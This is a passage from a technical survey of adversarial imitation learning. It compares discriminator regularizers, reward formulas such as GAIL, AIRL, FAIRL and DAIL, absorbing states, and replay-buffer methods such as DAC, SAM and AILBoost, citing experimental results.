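The "unregularized" discriminator trained very slowly, which may explain why GAIL needed so little regularization here. Chirra and colleagues used PPO and, by their listed settings, updated the discriminator once per 1,024 environment steps at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴. At that rate, a weight could move by about 0.3 per million steps, less than in the slowest runs of Orsini and colleagues.

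The inputs also differ, since MinAtar's observations are small grids of on-off cells. Moving an object by one cell changes two of them, so under spectral normalization the logit can change by at most √2, even if that move decides whether the player survives. GAIL's reward may therefore have stayed too flat to guide the policy. DAIL's reward drops more sharply as the logit becomes negative, which would fit its score of 0.80 with the same regularizer. Rerunning GAIL with the normalized logit multiplied by a constant would test this explanation.

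### An order for trying them

The simplest starting point is a discriminator that has one hidden layer of 64 units and learns slowly. A learning rate of 10⁻⁶ is sensible with one update per environment step, but it can be much higher with far fewer updates.

If logits on held-out demonstrations still fall well below those on the training demonstrations, or if the task is as hard as Humanoid, a gradient penalty is the safest addition. It came close to the top in the large sweep and did reasonably well on MinAtar. Spectral normalization and strong weight decay need less computation and are worth trying next, but spectral normalization is a poor choice if it leaves all the logits near zero. For human demonstrations, a narrower network and the positive-unlabeled loss are worth trying early.

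If the held-out logits look fine but the return keeps swinging, the C-GAIL penalty with k = 1 is worth trying because it takes only one extra line of code. The information bottleneck and the diffusion discriminator require a new architecture, so they can wait until the simpler methods have failed. DRAIL is most promising when demonstrations are few or the policy will have to start from unfamiliar states.

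## Choosing the function that turns discriminator output into reward

The discriminator's output affects the policy only through a reward formula. Changing the formula takes one line of code and leaves the discriminator's loss unchanged, but it can determine whether a robot learns to walk or to fall over quickly.

### Five formulas

All the common rewards depend only on the discriminator's logit, written ℓ here. At a logit of −2, the policy visits a state-action pair about seven times as often as the expert, and at 2 the expert visits it about seven times as often as the policy. GAIL's reward, −log(1 − D), equals log(1 + e^ℓ). The reward log D equals −log(1 + e^−ℓ), and adding the two gives ℓ, the AIRL reward. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (2019) introduced FAIRL, whose reward is −ℓ·e^ℓ. Chirra and colleagues found the DAIL formula by automated search.

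| Reward | Method | Divergence | ℓ = −2 (D = 0.12) | ℓ = 0 (D = 0.5) | ℓ = 2 (D = 0.88) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | GAIL | Jensen–Shannon | 0.13 | 0.69 | 2.13 |
| log D | – | unnamed | −2.13 | −0.69 | −0.13 |
| ℓ | AIRL | reverse KL | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| −ℓ·e^ℓ | FAIRL | forward KL | 0.27 | 0 | −14.78 |
| 0.5·sigmoid(ℓ)·(tanh(ℓ) + 1) | DAIL | none | 0.002 | 0.25 | 0.86 |

The divergences are derived assuming an ideal discriminator and episodes of equal length. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of P from Q is the average of log(P/Q) over samples from P. The AIRL reward averages log(ρ_E/ρ_π) over the policy's data, which gives minus the KL divergence of the policy from the expert (reverse KL). In FAIRL, the factor e^ℓ = ρ_E/ρ_π turns an average over the policy's data into one over the expert's, which gives minus the KL divergence of the expert from the policy (forward KL). The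 divergence for log D is the reverse KL minus the KL divergence of the policy from an equal mixture of the policy and expert data.

The GAIL reward is almost flat for negative logits, so a bad fall and a slightly better one earn about the same. It grows without limit on pairs that the policy visits far too rarely. The log D reward instead penalizes bad behavior without limit and is almost flat for positive logits. The AIRL reward is linear in the logit and unbounded in both directions, while the DAIL reward stays between 0 and 1.

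FAIRL's reward peaks at 0.37 when ℓ = −1, then drops to −15 at ℓ = 2 and −742 at ℓ = 5. According to Chirra and colleagues, FAIRL's inventors argue that this makes the policy spread out and cover the expert's behavior from the outside in. A small example suggests a worse outcome. If the expert spends half its time in each of two postures, while the policy spends 60% in posture A and 40% in posture B, the FAIRL rewards are 0.15 for A and −0.28 for B. Their average over the policy's data is −0.02, which is exactly minus the forward KL, as expected from the theory. But the policy update treats the two rewards as fixed and shifts the policy toward A, which it already overuses. At 70% the rewards are 0.24 and −0.85, so the update favors A even more strongly. The same happens for any logit above −1, where the FAIRL reward falls as the logit rises. The reward can move a poor policy closer to the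 expert, but it moves a good one further away. The other four formulas always increase with the logit and would favor B.

### Early endings and absorbing states

Positive rewards encourage the policy to prolong episodes, and negative rewards encourage it to end them early. Adding an absorbing state, an artificial state that every finished episode enters and never leaves, counters both biases. This state appears in the expert's data as well as the policy's, so the discriminator learns a reward for it, and the policy benefits from stopping early only if the expert also stopped early.

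*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal et al., 2018) proposed this remedy and illustrated the problem with an expert who reaches a goal in two steps. Suppose the policy takes the first step, goes back, and then takes both of the expert's steps. An ideal discriminator gives D = 1/2 for the first step, 0 for the step back and 2/3 for the last step. With the GAIL reward and γ = 0.99, the detour earns 2.44 and the direct route 1.78.

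Five of the tasks that Orsini and colleagues used have variable-length episodes, and longer episodes correspond to better behavior. On these tasks, −log(1 − D) did much better than the other rewards when there was no absorbing state. Adding an absorbing state eliminated this advantage, so most of it probably came from the sign of the reward.

Blondé and colleagues used absorbing states throughout and still got far better results with −log(1 − D) than with the logit. The gap was smaller on Half-Cheetah, their only task where episodes can't end early, which again suggests that the reward's sign explains the difference. Their formal setup sets the discount factor to zero at the absorbing state. If their code does the same, the learned reward for ending an episode counts once instead of at every later step, and part of the sign bias remains.

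### Machine-generated and human demonstrations

In the sweep by Orsini and colleagues, the discriminator's logit was the best reward with absorbing states for every task with machine-generated demonstrations. The reward log D was only marginally worse, while −log(1 − D) underperformed on Humanoid and the pen task. On the two tasks with human demonstrations, −log(1 − D) did best.

Orsini and colleagues suspect that this is because the Jensen–Shannon divergence is bounded and the reverse KL is not. Their simulated hand can't reproduce the timing of the human recordings exactly, so it will visit some pairs that the human never did. If one of these pairs has a logit of −10, its AIRL reward cancels out the reward from five pairs with a logit of 2, while its GAIL reward is slightly above zero. The explanation is plausible, but the sweep did not test it separately, and two tasks are little evidence.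 It also relies on a bound on the divergence, not on the reward, since the GAIL reward has no upper limit.

The reverse KL also suits human data because people often solve the same task in several ways, such as steering left or right around an obstacle. A policy that has to cover both may steer into the obstacle. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (2019) found that minimizing the reverse KL produced policies that safely followed some of the demonstrated ways, whereas the forward KL and Jensen–Shannon divergences often led to unsafe behavior. For human demonstrations, −log(1 − D) is still a reasonable first choice, but the logit is worth testing when mixing two good solutions would be dangerous.

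FAIRL did much worse than the other three rewards in the wide sweep, mostly with off-policy algorithms. Orsini and colleagues attribute this to the exponential term, because limiting the size of the reward helped FAIRL significantly. The wrong slope near the expert's behavior may also have contributed, and limiting the reward would not fix that.

### A reward function found by search

The reward formulas of GAIL, AIRL and FAIRL correspond to known divergences, but this doesn't guarantee that training with them works well. *f-GAIL* learned the divergence along with the policy. Chirra and colleagues later dropped the requirement that the formula correspond to a divergence and searched directly for formulas that produce good policies.

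The search started from the four older formulas in the table. In each of ten rounds, it picked 20 random pairs of formulas and gave each pair's code and scores to GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI language model, which wrote a new formula intended to combine their strengths. The program then trained policies with each new formula and kept the ten best formulas overall. It tested 200 candidates in about three hours, all on the MinAtar version of Space Invaders. It scored each formula by the Wasserstein distance between the trained policy's state-action pairs and those in the demonstrations, so it did not need the true reward.

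The best reward function found in the search was 0.5·sigmoid(ℓ)·(tanh(ℓ) + 1). On Space Invaders, it reduced the Wasserstein distance by 20% and raised the normalized return by 12.5% compared with GAIL, the best of the starting formulas. It also beat GAIL on that game when the agent was trained with A2C instead of PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm used in the search.

Tests on other tasks matter more, since the search had optimized the formula for Space Invaders. The table below compares DAIL with two alternatives on a scale from 0 (random policy) to 1 (expert). One alternative uses the squared Hellinger distance, another divergence, which gives the reward √(ρ_E/ρ_π) − 1. The other, in the last column, is a formula from OpenAI-ES, an evolutionary search that tested the same number of candidates without using a language model.

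| Task | DAIL | Squared Hellinger | OpenAI-ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 0.66 | −0.02 | 1.27 |
| Breakout | 1.01 | −0.01 | 0.38 |
| Ant | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.51 |
| Half-Cheetah | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Hopper | 1.65 | 1.49 | 1.09 |
| Reacher | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Walker | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.73 |

On the five robot tasks, DAIL's average was significantly higher than those of the four older formulas, but its median was slightly below AIRL's, and AIRL beat it on Reacher. The Hellinger reward came close to DAIL or beat it on all five tasks, but failed completely on the two games. This is probably because the Hellinger reward is negative whenever the logit is, and the games can end early, while the robot episodes have a fixed length. Adding 1 to the reward would be an easy way to test this, since it would make the reward positive without changing which policy is best in fixed-length episodes.

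The search probably favored positive rewards, since Space Invaders can end early too. Of the ten best formulas from two separate runs on that game, eight are never negative and the other two go only slightly below zero. Comparing DAIL with GAIL, whose reward is also always positive, is therefore a better test of the shape of DAIL's formula than comparing it with AIRL.

Chirra and colleagues attribute DAIL's advantage over GAIL to the logits that occur in training. Most lie between −1 and 0, with a tail down to about −2, which they associate with nearly random behavior. The GAIL reward at −2 is 0.13, so six such steps earn more than one step at a logit of 0. Under DAIL, it takes 117 such steps. A policy therefore gains little under DAIL by prolonging bad play.

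An ablation on Space Invaders supports this. The full formula did best, 0.5·(tanh(ℓ) + 1) came second and sigmoid(ℓ) came last. Because 0.5·(tanh(ℓ) + 1) equals sigmoid(2ℓ), the experiment compared three S-shaped curves that differ mainly in how quickly they approach zero. At a logit of −1.8, the best curve gives 0.004, the second 0.03 and the last 0.14. A separate search on Breakout also favored steep curves. The winner was equivalent to sigmoid(3ℓ), and the DAIL formula multiplied by 2 came third.

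The steepness becomes a weakness if the discriminator separates the data too well. At a logit of −5, DAIL's reward is 0.0000003, so a policy whose samples all lie there gets almost no signal to learn from. The AIRL reward would still differ between −5 and −4. DAIL is worth trying only if most of the policy's logits stay above about −2, which depends on the regularizer and on how fast the discriminator learns. This may partly explain why DAIL's lead over GAIL changed with the regularizer.

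DAIL also has no convergence guarantee, because it doesn't correspond to a divergence. Matching the expert is still an equilibrium in principle, since every logit is then 0 and every reward is 0.25. Chirra and colleagues note that DAIL uses the same formula throughout training, although a different one might work better in the early or late stages. They also note that they haven't tested it on larger benchmarks such as the full Atari suite. All their demonstrations came from trained policies, so DAIL's performance with human data is unknown.

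### Clipping, rescaling and normalization

Clipping replaces every reward beyond a threshold with the threshold. Orsini and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.5 to 50. Clipping helped FAIRL a lot and −log(1 − D) slightly, but it didn't help the other rewards, and their best configuration doesn't use it. A low threshold also discards information. Clipping the logit at ±0.5 gives the same reward to all pairs with D below 0.38, which early in training may include nearly everything the policy does. Clipping makes more sense as protection against rare extreme rewards. In the deterministic runs of Wang and colleagues, for example, a cap of 5 prevented many failures. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) clips logit-based rewards for a language model for the same purpose.

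Some code clips the reward implicitly. Blondé and colleagues add a tiny constant inside the logarithms so that D = 1 doesn't produce an infinite reward. A constant of 10⁻⁸ would cap the GAIL reward at 18.4. Computing the reward as log(1 + e^ℓ) with a numerically stable softplus function makes the constant unnecessary, so the reward is capped only if the implementer chooses to cap it.

A bounded formula limits the reward without a separate clipping step. *Unlocking the Potential of Soft Actor-Critic for Imitation Learning* (2025), which trains walking robots, computes the reward from an unbounded discriminator score f as 1 − 0.25(f − 1)², with negative values set to zero. The reward reaches its maximum of 1 at f = 1 and is zero for scores of −1 or less.

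Rescaling all rewards by a constant doesn't change which policy earns the most, but it changes the reward's weight relative to an entropy bonus or a second reward. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Plasma Shape Control via Zero-shot Generative Reinforcement Learning*, trained a controller for the magnetic coils of a fusion device with an imitation reward and a reward for moving toward a target plasma shape. They replaced the GAIL reward, −log(1 − D), with the logit, partly because the GAIL reward hardly penalizes bad actions. The logit is unbounded, so they had to rescale the combined reward during training to limit its variance. They report no runs without the rescaling, so its contribution is unclear.

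Normalization with running statistics can hurt performance when the reward keeps changing. Blondé and colleagues tested two versions in off-policy GAIL. Return normalization standardizes returns using their whole history, while Pop-Art rescales the critic's targets and adjusts the critic's last layer to compensate. Neither helped on any task, and both made performance significantly worse on Hopper and Walker.

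They attribute this to the statistics including returns from outdated rewards. Suppose typical returns rise from 5 early in training to 60 later. If the history contains equal numbers of both, its standard deviation is about 27, so a difference of 3 between two current behaviors shrinks to about 0.1, which makes them hard for the critic to distinguish. Blondé and colleagues avoid outdated rewards in the critic's targets by recomputing every stored transition's reward with the latest discriminator, but a running average can't be corrected this way.

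## Reusing past experience through a replay buffer

A system must store old transitions to recompute their rewards, and the original GAIL did not do this. On the Walker task, Ho and Ermon discarded each batch of 50,000 steps after a single policy update.

TRPO needs fresh data because it estimates an action's value from the rewards that followed it, and these depend on what the policy did next. If an early policy recovered well from a lean but fell a second later for another reason, the low total reward is a poor estimate of the recovery's value to a policy that no longer falls. These totals also vary a lot between episodes, so each update has to average over many steps.

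An off-policy critic learns from single transitions instead. Its target for Q(s, a) is

r(s, a) + γQ(s′, a′),

where a′ is the action that the current policy would choose in the next state s′. Only s, a and s′ come from the recording, and the robot's response to a torque doesn't depend on which policy applied it. A transition from the start of training is therefore still useful a million steps later. The replay buffer is the store that holds these transitions.

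### Discriminator-Actor-Critic

Kostrikov and colleagues' method, Discriminator-Actor-Critic (DAC), combines GAIL with TD3, an off-policy algorithm that trains a deterministic policy. One round of DAC goes as follows.

1. Run the policy for one episode and add its transitions (s, a, s′) to the buffer, without rewards. If the episode ended early, add the transitions into and within the absorbing state.
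2. For every step of that episode, draw one batch of pairs from the buffer and an equally large batch from the demonstrations. Update the discriminator by cross-entropy with a gradient penalty.
3. For every step of that episode, draw another batch from the buffer, compute each transition's reward as the current discriminator's logit, and make one TD3 update.

TD3 trains two critics and uses the smaller of their estimates in the target, because a policy trained to maximize Q tends to choose actions that the critic overestimates. It updates the actor after every second batch, shifting the policy's actions in the direction that increases Q. A million environment steps therefore give about a million critic updates and half a million actor updates. With Ho and Ermon's batches of 50,000 steps, the same million steps would give 20 policy updates.

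Step 3 recomputes the rewards because they go out of date. Suppose the policy produces a good stride by chance early on, when D is 0.99 and the logit is 4.6. Once it strides this way all the time, D falls to 0.5 and the logit to 0. If the buffer kept the original rewards, the critic would train on nearly identical strides with rewards of 4.6 and 0, and its estimate would fall somewhere in between. Recomputing takes only one pass through a small network. *Off-policy Imitation Learning from Visual Inputs* (2021) also recomputes rewards, but from camera images.

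The critic's loss must not change the discriminator, although the reward links the two networks. Otherwise, training could reduce the critic's error by making the reward easier to predict instead of making the critic more accurate. In most software, this means treating the reward as a constant during the critic update.

### How much interaction replay saves

With four demonstrations and ten seeds per task, DAC needed about a tenth as much environment interaction as GAIL on average. GAIL took up to 25 million steps with TRPO, and in one example about 10 million with PPO. Within the first million steps, DAC outperformed GAIL on every task, but that cutoff favors DAC because GAIL has completed only a small part of its training by then. DAC also adds a gradient penalty and absorbing states, so replay may not account for the whole improvement.

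Blondé and Kalousis (2018), in *Sample-Efficient Imitation Learning via Generative Adversarial Nets*, developed a similar method at about the same time, called SAM, which uses DDPG, the predecessor of TD3. On five MuJoCo tasks, ranging from a pendulum to the Walker, SAM reached expert level with 10 to 100 times fewer steps than GAIL. Both methods used the same discriminator code, so differences in that code can't explain the gap. However, the four seeds appear to have shared averaged gradients, which would mean they were not independent runs. SAM also generally took longer in real time because it does more computation per step.

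The sweep by Orsini and colleagues is a broader test because it tested PPO and the off-policy algorithms with the same range of discriminators, regularizers and reward formulas. PPO still learned much more slowly, so the off-policy algorithms' faster learning doesn't depend on the other changes in DAC or SAM.

Blondé and Kalousis also tested some common additions to replay. Adding a critic target with several steps of reward sped up and stabilized learning. Prioritized replay, which draws transitions more often if the critic predicts them badly, prevented SAM from learning reliably. They suspect that it oversamples transitions to which the discriminator has wrongly given high rewards.

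Because its policy is deterministic, SAM could also have improved the policy's actions by following the gradient of the reward directly, without the critic. Mixing in this gradient made the results worse, since it doesn't account for anything after the current step.

### A discriminator trained on a mixture of policies

The critic can learn from any transition, but the discriminator has to estimate how often the current policy visits each pair, and old data gives the wrong frequencies. With negatives from the buffer R, it maximizes

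mean_E[log D] + mean_R[log(1 − D)].

The ideal logit is then log(ρ_E/ρ_R), where ρ_R is the average occupancy measure of all the policies that filled the buffer. As *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching* (2019) points out, this measures how the expert differs from the buffer, not from the policy.

If the buffer holds equal amounts of data from 100 policies, the current policy supplies only 1% of the negatives. Suppose the expert and the current policy each spend 2% of their time on a movement that the earlier policies never make. The correct logit is 0, but the movement makes up just 0.02% of the buffer, so the density ratio is 100 and the logit is 4.6. If the current policy instead spends 4% of its time on the movement, the correct logit is −0.7 but the buffer gives 3.9, so the reward still favors a movement the policy already overuses.

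The error can also go the other way. If the expert and the current policy both lean forward 1% of the time, but the 99 older policies did so 20% of the time, the logit for leaning forward is −3 instead of 0. The policy then learns to avoid a posture that the expert sometimes uses.

An importance weight would correct this:

mean_E[log D] + mean_R[(ρ_π/ρ_R) log(1 − D)].

The weight ρ_π/ρ_R is large for pairs that the current policy visits more often than the buffer contains them, and small for pairs that it has stopped visiting. On average, the weighted buffer data counts the same as fresh data. Kostrikov and colleagues write down this correction but leave it out of DAC, because the two densities are hard to estimate and the weights could make the updates very noisy. They found that DAC worked well without it. *Learning from Guided Play* (2021) also derives the weighted objective and then drops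 the weight, even though its buffer serves policies for several tasks at once.

As an extreme example of this noise, suppose the 100 policies visit entirely different pairs. The weight is then 100 for the current policy's data and 0 for everything else. A batch of 256 contains fewer than three useful negatives on average, and about 8% of batches contain none. Another classifier could be trained to estimate the weights by separating fresh data from the buffer, but the fresh data this requires would be enough to train the discriminator directly.

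In practice, the mixture does less harm than the example with 100 policies suggests, because successive policies resemble each other. If a share c of the buffer comes from policies that behave like the current one, the logit can be too high by at most log(1/c). This bound is 4.6 for a share of 1% and 0.7 for a share of 50%. SAM gets a similar effect by training the discriminator alternately on newly collected data and on the buffer. If the batches are equally large, at least half of the negatives come from the current policy. The logit can still be far too low for pairs that only old policies visited often.

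Orsini and colleagues tried discriminator buffers of 300,000, 1 million and 3 million transitions, and the largest worked best. If the mixture did serious damage, a smaller buffer should have worked better, because it discards data from old policies sooner. Old negatives may help by keeping the discriminator trained on mistakes that the policy could return to, and a larger set is also harder to memorize. But even 300,000 transitions come from many policies, so the experiment doesn't compare replay with using only the latest episodes.

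### How the mixture makes the reward drift

On-policy rewards change when the policy or the discriminator changes. With a replay buffer, rewards also change when the buffer's contents change. For example, suppose the newest policy is frozen but keeps collecting data. For the movement that made up 2% of both the expert's and that policy's time, the ideal logit drops from 4.6 to 0.7 by the time the buffer has doubled in size, although the policy's behavior is the same. The logit eventually reaches 0 if the buffer discards its oldest data when full, but only approaches 0 if the buffer never discards anything.

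This delay can make the policy overcorrect. Suppose the expert spends half its time in posture A and half in posture B, and a buffer of 900,000 steps contains 60% A. The logits are −0.18 for A and 0.22 for B, so a policy that simply maximizes the reward would always choose B. The policy would stay far from the expert's behavior for the 180,000 steps of B needed to balance the buffer. An on-policy discriminator would start to penalize B as soon as the policy overused it. Real policies change more gradually than this, but the reward still pushes the average of all past policies, not necessarily the latest one, toward the expert. Blondé and Kalousis compare replay to fictitious play, a game theory procedure in which each player responds to the other's average past behavior.

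Some of the drift comes from the discriminator's own training. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) tested this with Adversarial Motion Priors (AMP), a relative of GAIL whose discriminator takes pairs of successive states as input. It froze the policy after 2, 5 and 10 million samples and kept training the discriminator. The rewards varied widely across several runs of the frozen policy. Random differences between the runs may explain part of this variation, but policy updates can't, because the policy had stopped learning.

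Recomputing the rewards keeps each batch consistent, but the critic's estimate for the next state still reflects rewards from earlier updates. The critic can catch up only if it learns faster than the reward drifts. This may be another reason very low discriminator learning rates worked well in the sweep by Orsini and colleagues.

### AILBoost's weighted ensemble

If replay pushes the average policy toward the expert, one solution is to keep the average policy. *Adversarial Imitation Learning via Boosting* (Chang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) does this with AILBoost. Boosting builds a strong predictor by adding weak ones, each correcting the errors of the combination so far, and in AILBoost the weak predictors are policies. For tasks without images, one round goes as follows.

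1. Collect 1,000 state-action pairs with the newest policy and store them as a separate group.
2. Update the discriminator 100 times on expert data and buffer data, weighting each group by its policy's weight.
3. Starting from the newest policy, make 1,000 updates with SAC to get the next policy. SAC samples the whole buffer evenly and uses the latest reward.
4. Multiply all existing weights by 0.95 and give the new policy a weight of 0.05.

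The final result is the whole ensemble. At the start of each episode, the system picks one policy at random according to the weights and uses it until the episode ends.

The discriminator is an unrestricted function g that maximizes

mean_E[−e^g] + Σᵢ αᵢ mean_i[g],

where αᵢ is the weight of policy i and mean_i is the average over its data. For a single pair, the derivative is −ρ_E·e^g + ρ_mix, where ρ_mix is the weighted occupancy measure of the ensemble. Setting it to zero gives g = log(ρ_mix/ρ_E). The reward is −g, so it equals log(ρ_E/ρ_mix), the same log density ratio as the logit reward but with the ensemble in place of the buffer. An overcorrecting policy is no longer a problem, since it enters the ensemble with a weight of only 5%. In theory, this procedure reduces the reverse KL divergence between the ensemble and the expert, provided that each round finds the best discriminator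 and policy and the divergence is smooth.

SAC can sample the buffer evenly because its critic doesn't need the samples to match the current policy's frequencies. The 14 newest policies carry about half of the weight in the discriminator's data, compared with 14% in an evenly weighted buffer of 100 policies.

Chang and colleagues tested AILBoost on five tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, another set of simulated robots, with one to ten demonstrations and three seeds. It scored higher on average than DAC, behavioral cloning and two other imitation methods, ValueDICE and IQ-Learn, and it matched the expert with a single demonstration. But it had only about a 50% chance of beating DAC on a randomly chosen task, so its higher average comes from large gains on some tasks. Its advantage was clearest on harder tasks, such as making a humanoid stand. On two tasks with image inputs, it did as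 well as DAC or better.

The comparison doesn't show that the weighting caused these gains, because AILBoost also updates its discriminator and policy on a different schedule from DAC, and the schedule alone changed how fast AILBoost learned. Chang and colleagues tried weights between 0.05 and 0.95 for the newest policy and settled on 0.05, which keeps old data the longest. This fits the finding that large discriminator buffers work well. The weighted buffer is worth trying for someone who already runs DAC if the latest policy keeps overcorrecting. The ensemble takes more memory, but one can drop the oldest policies because their weights are tiny.

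### Why AIRL's discriminator breaks with old data

AIRL has another problem with replay, because its logit, f − log π(a|s), contains the current policy's probability of the action. This makes sense when the action came from the current policy. But most actions in a buffer come from older policies, and the current policy may assign them almost zero probability.

If a Gaussian policy has one action dimension and a standard deviation of 0.1, the term −log π(a|s) lies between −1.4 and 0.6 for actions within two standard deviations of the mean. For an action from an older policy that is 0.6 away from the current mean, the term is 16.6. Unless f is very low there, the discriminator assigns a probability near 1 that this old action came from the expert. The action also gets a very high reward. The critic learns this reward, and the policy then moves back toward its earlier behavior. SAC makes this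 worse because it also adds a bonus for improbable actions. This probably explains why the term was so harmful with SAC in the sweep by Orsini and colleagues.

*Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arnob, 2020) kept the term in the discriminator but removed it from the policy's reward. The best of four variants trained the policy on the learned state reward g(s) alone, without the action probability or the h terms. Arnob chose it after testing on one task with one seed because the difference was so large. In later tests with ten seeds, it outperformed DAC on Hopper and Walker and did about as well on Half-Cheetah and Ant.

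The learned reward transferred less well. Arnob used it to train new policies in two altered environments. This worked in a maze with a moved wall, though the results were very uneven, and failed on an ant with two disabled legs. Fu and colleagues had succeeded on the same ant with on-policy AIRL. Arnob suspects that the ant's leg sizes had favored the original method. The discriminator's remaining action term may also have contributed to the failure, because it still misjudges old data and may distort g. Someone who only needs a policy can avoid the problem by using an ordinary discriminator with the logit as the reward. For learning a reward to use later, on-policy AIRL has better evidence.

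### Off-policy systems from 2025

Some recent systems use replay for only part of the training. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* keeps buffers of expert and model-written reasoning for its discriminator, while the language model learns on-policy. The buffers are meant to give the discriminator more varied data and make the reward more stable, not to reduce the amount of interaction needed. The system also updates the discriminator several times per policy update so that it keeps up with the policy.

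Other methods follow DAC more closely. For example, *Unlocking the Potential of Soft Actor-Critic for Imitation Learning* combines SAC with an AMP discriminator and a gradient penalty.

Sen and Bhatnagar (2025), in *Enabling Off-Policy Imitation Learning with Deep Actor-Critic Stabilization*, remove the separate discriminator. They argue that an ideal reward would be log 1 = 0 for expert pairs and log 0.5 = −0.69 for the policy's own, and build these two constants into the critic's targets. The reward for a stored transition then never changes. On a two-legged walking task with 100 demonstrations, the method reached a return of about 300, close to the expert's level, within 200,000 steps. GAIL learned more slowly and leveled off at a lower return. This comparison covers one task and includes no off-policy competitor, and the returns varied a lot during training, so we can't say whether the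 method improves on DAC.

Two older methods avoid the mismatch by changing the training problem. ValueDICE rewrites the objective so that it doesn't need samples from the current policy, while *Deterministic and Discriminative Imitation (D2-Imitation)* (2021) sorts transitions into two buffers and drops the adversarial game.

### Practical settings

Orsini and colleagues tested the main replay settings on all ten of their tasks:

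| Setting | Values tested | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| Learning algorithm | PPO, SAC, TD3, D4PG | SAC, TD3 or D4PG |
| Buffer for the critic and policy | 300,000 to 3 million transitions | 3 million; in most tasks, never delete data |
| Buffer for the discriminator | 300,000 to 3 million transitions | 3 million |
| Batch size | 64 to 1,024 | Little effect with one batch per environment step |
| Batches processed together | 1 to 64 | 8 |

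Arnob reports that DAC improved when SAC replaced TD3, but the three off-policy algorithms performed about equally well in the much larger sweep. SAC is a reasonable default because its stochastic policy avoids the exploding gradients that Wang and colleagues found with deterministic policies.

A buffer of 3 million Walker transitions takes only about half a gigabyte, since each transition contains 40 numbers. Image observations are much larger: Chang and colleagues used stacks of three 84-by-84 color frames, which take about 64 kilobytes each. Three million stacks would fill 190 gigabytes unless the software stored each frame only once, so memory often limits the buffer for image tasks. Chang and colleagues kept 1 million transitions.

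The number of updates matters more than the size of each batch. Orsini and colleagues measured the replay ratio, the average number of times the system draws each transition. At a fixed ratio of 256, smaller batches did better, probably because they allow more updates. Batches of 64 give four updates per environment step at that ratio, while batches of 1,024 give one every four steps. For most batch sizes, the best ratio was the one that gives one update per step, which for batches of 256 means using each transition about 256 times.

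Processing one small batch per environment step leaves a graphics card partly idle. Orsini and colleagues let the policy act for eight steps, then loaded eight batches at once and processed them one after the other. The number of updates stays the same, but the program moves data to the card only an eighth as often. Training ran two to three times faster, and the policy learned almost as much per environment step. Combining 16 or more batches made learning slightly worse, perhaps because the policy then acts for longer between updates.

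## Reducing interaction with expert data, resets and learned models

Replay lets the policy learn more from each environment step, but the policy still has to find expert-like behavior by trial and error. The demonstrations already contain that behavior, so using them for more than training the discriminator can shorten the search. A learned model of the environment can also replace some of the remaining real steps.

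### Starting from a cloned policy

The simplest way to reduce environment interaction is to pretrain the policy with behavioral cloning, then continue with adversarial training. In experiments by Orsini and colleagues, the pretrained policy usually lost its early advantage soon after adversarial training began, and the overall gain was very small in most environments. Their score is higher when a policy learns faster, so a lasting advantage would have raised it.

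An off-policy actor follows the critic's gradient, which at first points in arbitrary directions. Adam divides each gradient by its typical recent size, so even a tiny gradient moves the weights by nearly the full learning rate at each update. At a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, a weight can move by about 0.3 in 1,000 updates, which can ruin a behavior-cloned actor before the critic has learned anything. The critic can't learn much early on because an untrained discriminator outputs about 0.5 for everything.

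Training the discriminator and critic on the clone's data before the first policy update would address this cause directly. *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) takes a related approach, pretraining the reward together with the policy.

### Keeping the cloning loss throughout

Another option is never to drop the cloning loss. Silue, Amaya-Corredor and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid-AIRL*, trained the policy on

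(1 − α) × the AIRL policy loss + α × the average of −log π(a|s) over expert pairs.

Suppose a Gaussian policy has a standard deviation of 0.1, and an untrained critic pushes its mean action away from the expert's with a slope of 1. With α = 0.1, the cloning loss balances this push when the mean is 0.1² × 0.9/0.1 = 0.09 from the expert's action. Without the cloning loss, the mean would keep drifting. The loss provides this protection only near demonstrated states, and it still pulls the policy toward the expert's action later in training, when the critic may favor a better one.

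The cloning loss quickly makes the policy's actions resemble the expert's, so the discriminator soon receives few bad actions. Silue and colleagues therefore add Gaussian noise to the policy's actions before passing them to the discriminator, with a lot of noise on the first samples in each batch and little on the last.

Hybrid-AIRL learned faster and more steadily than AIRL on six standard control tasks, with ten runs each. On MountainCar, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, α near 0.1 worked well. Setting α to 1 hurt performance because it removes the adversarial part of the policy's training.

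They also tried two-player limit hold'em poker, using more than a million recorded decisions by human players. After adversarial training, they trained a new agent on each learned reward and had it play against an agent trained on the game's payoffs. The Hybrid-AIRL agent won 96 thousandths of a big blind per hand (the big blind is the larger forced bet), while the AIRL agent lost 693. Professionals consider 50 thousandths a large margin. But the opponent was a library's default agent. The tournament also didn't include a cloned player, so we can't tell how much adversarial training contributed beyond the cloning loss in poker.

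A cloning loss can also do harm when the demonstrations mix different ways of solving a task, because it may pull the policy toward their average (Ren, Swamy and colleagues, 2024, *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning*).

### Expert transitions in the policy's updates

Expert data can also go into the batches that train the critic and policy. Orsini and colleagues found that this helped only slightly, usually with 16 to 64 policy transitions per expert transition, and hurt performance on Humanoid. They attribute this partly to an overfitted discriminator. They also suggest that expert data mostly helps when rewards are sparse, whereas a discriminator gives a reward at every step.

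Ren and colleagues got much better results with HyPE, which trains SAC on a mixture of expert and policy data. They tested it on MuJoCo locomotion tasks with 64 demonstrations, and made the tasks harder by sometimes replacing the policy's action with a random one. HyPE reached expert performance in fewer steps than the other model-free methods, including one with an added cloning loss, and its lead grew as the tasks got harder.

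The number of demonstrations may explain part of the disagreement. Orsini and colleagues used 11 heavily subsampled demonstrations, so their discriminator could more easily memorize the expert data and assign it too much reward in the critic's updates. They also tuned many other settings, which leaves less room for any single addition to help.

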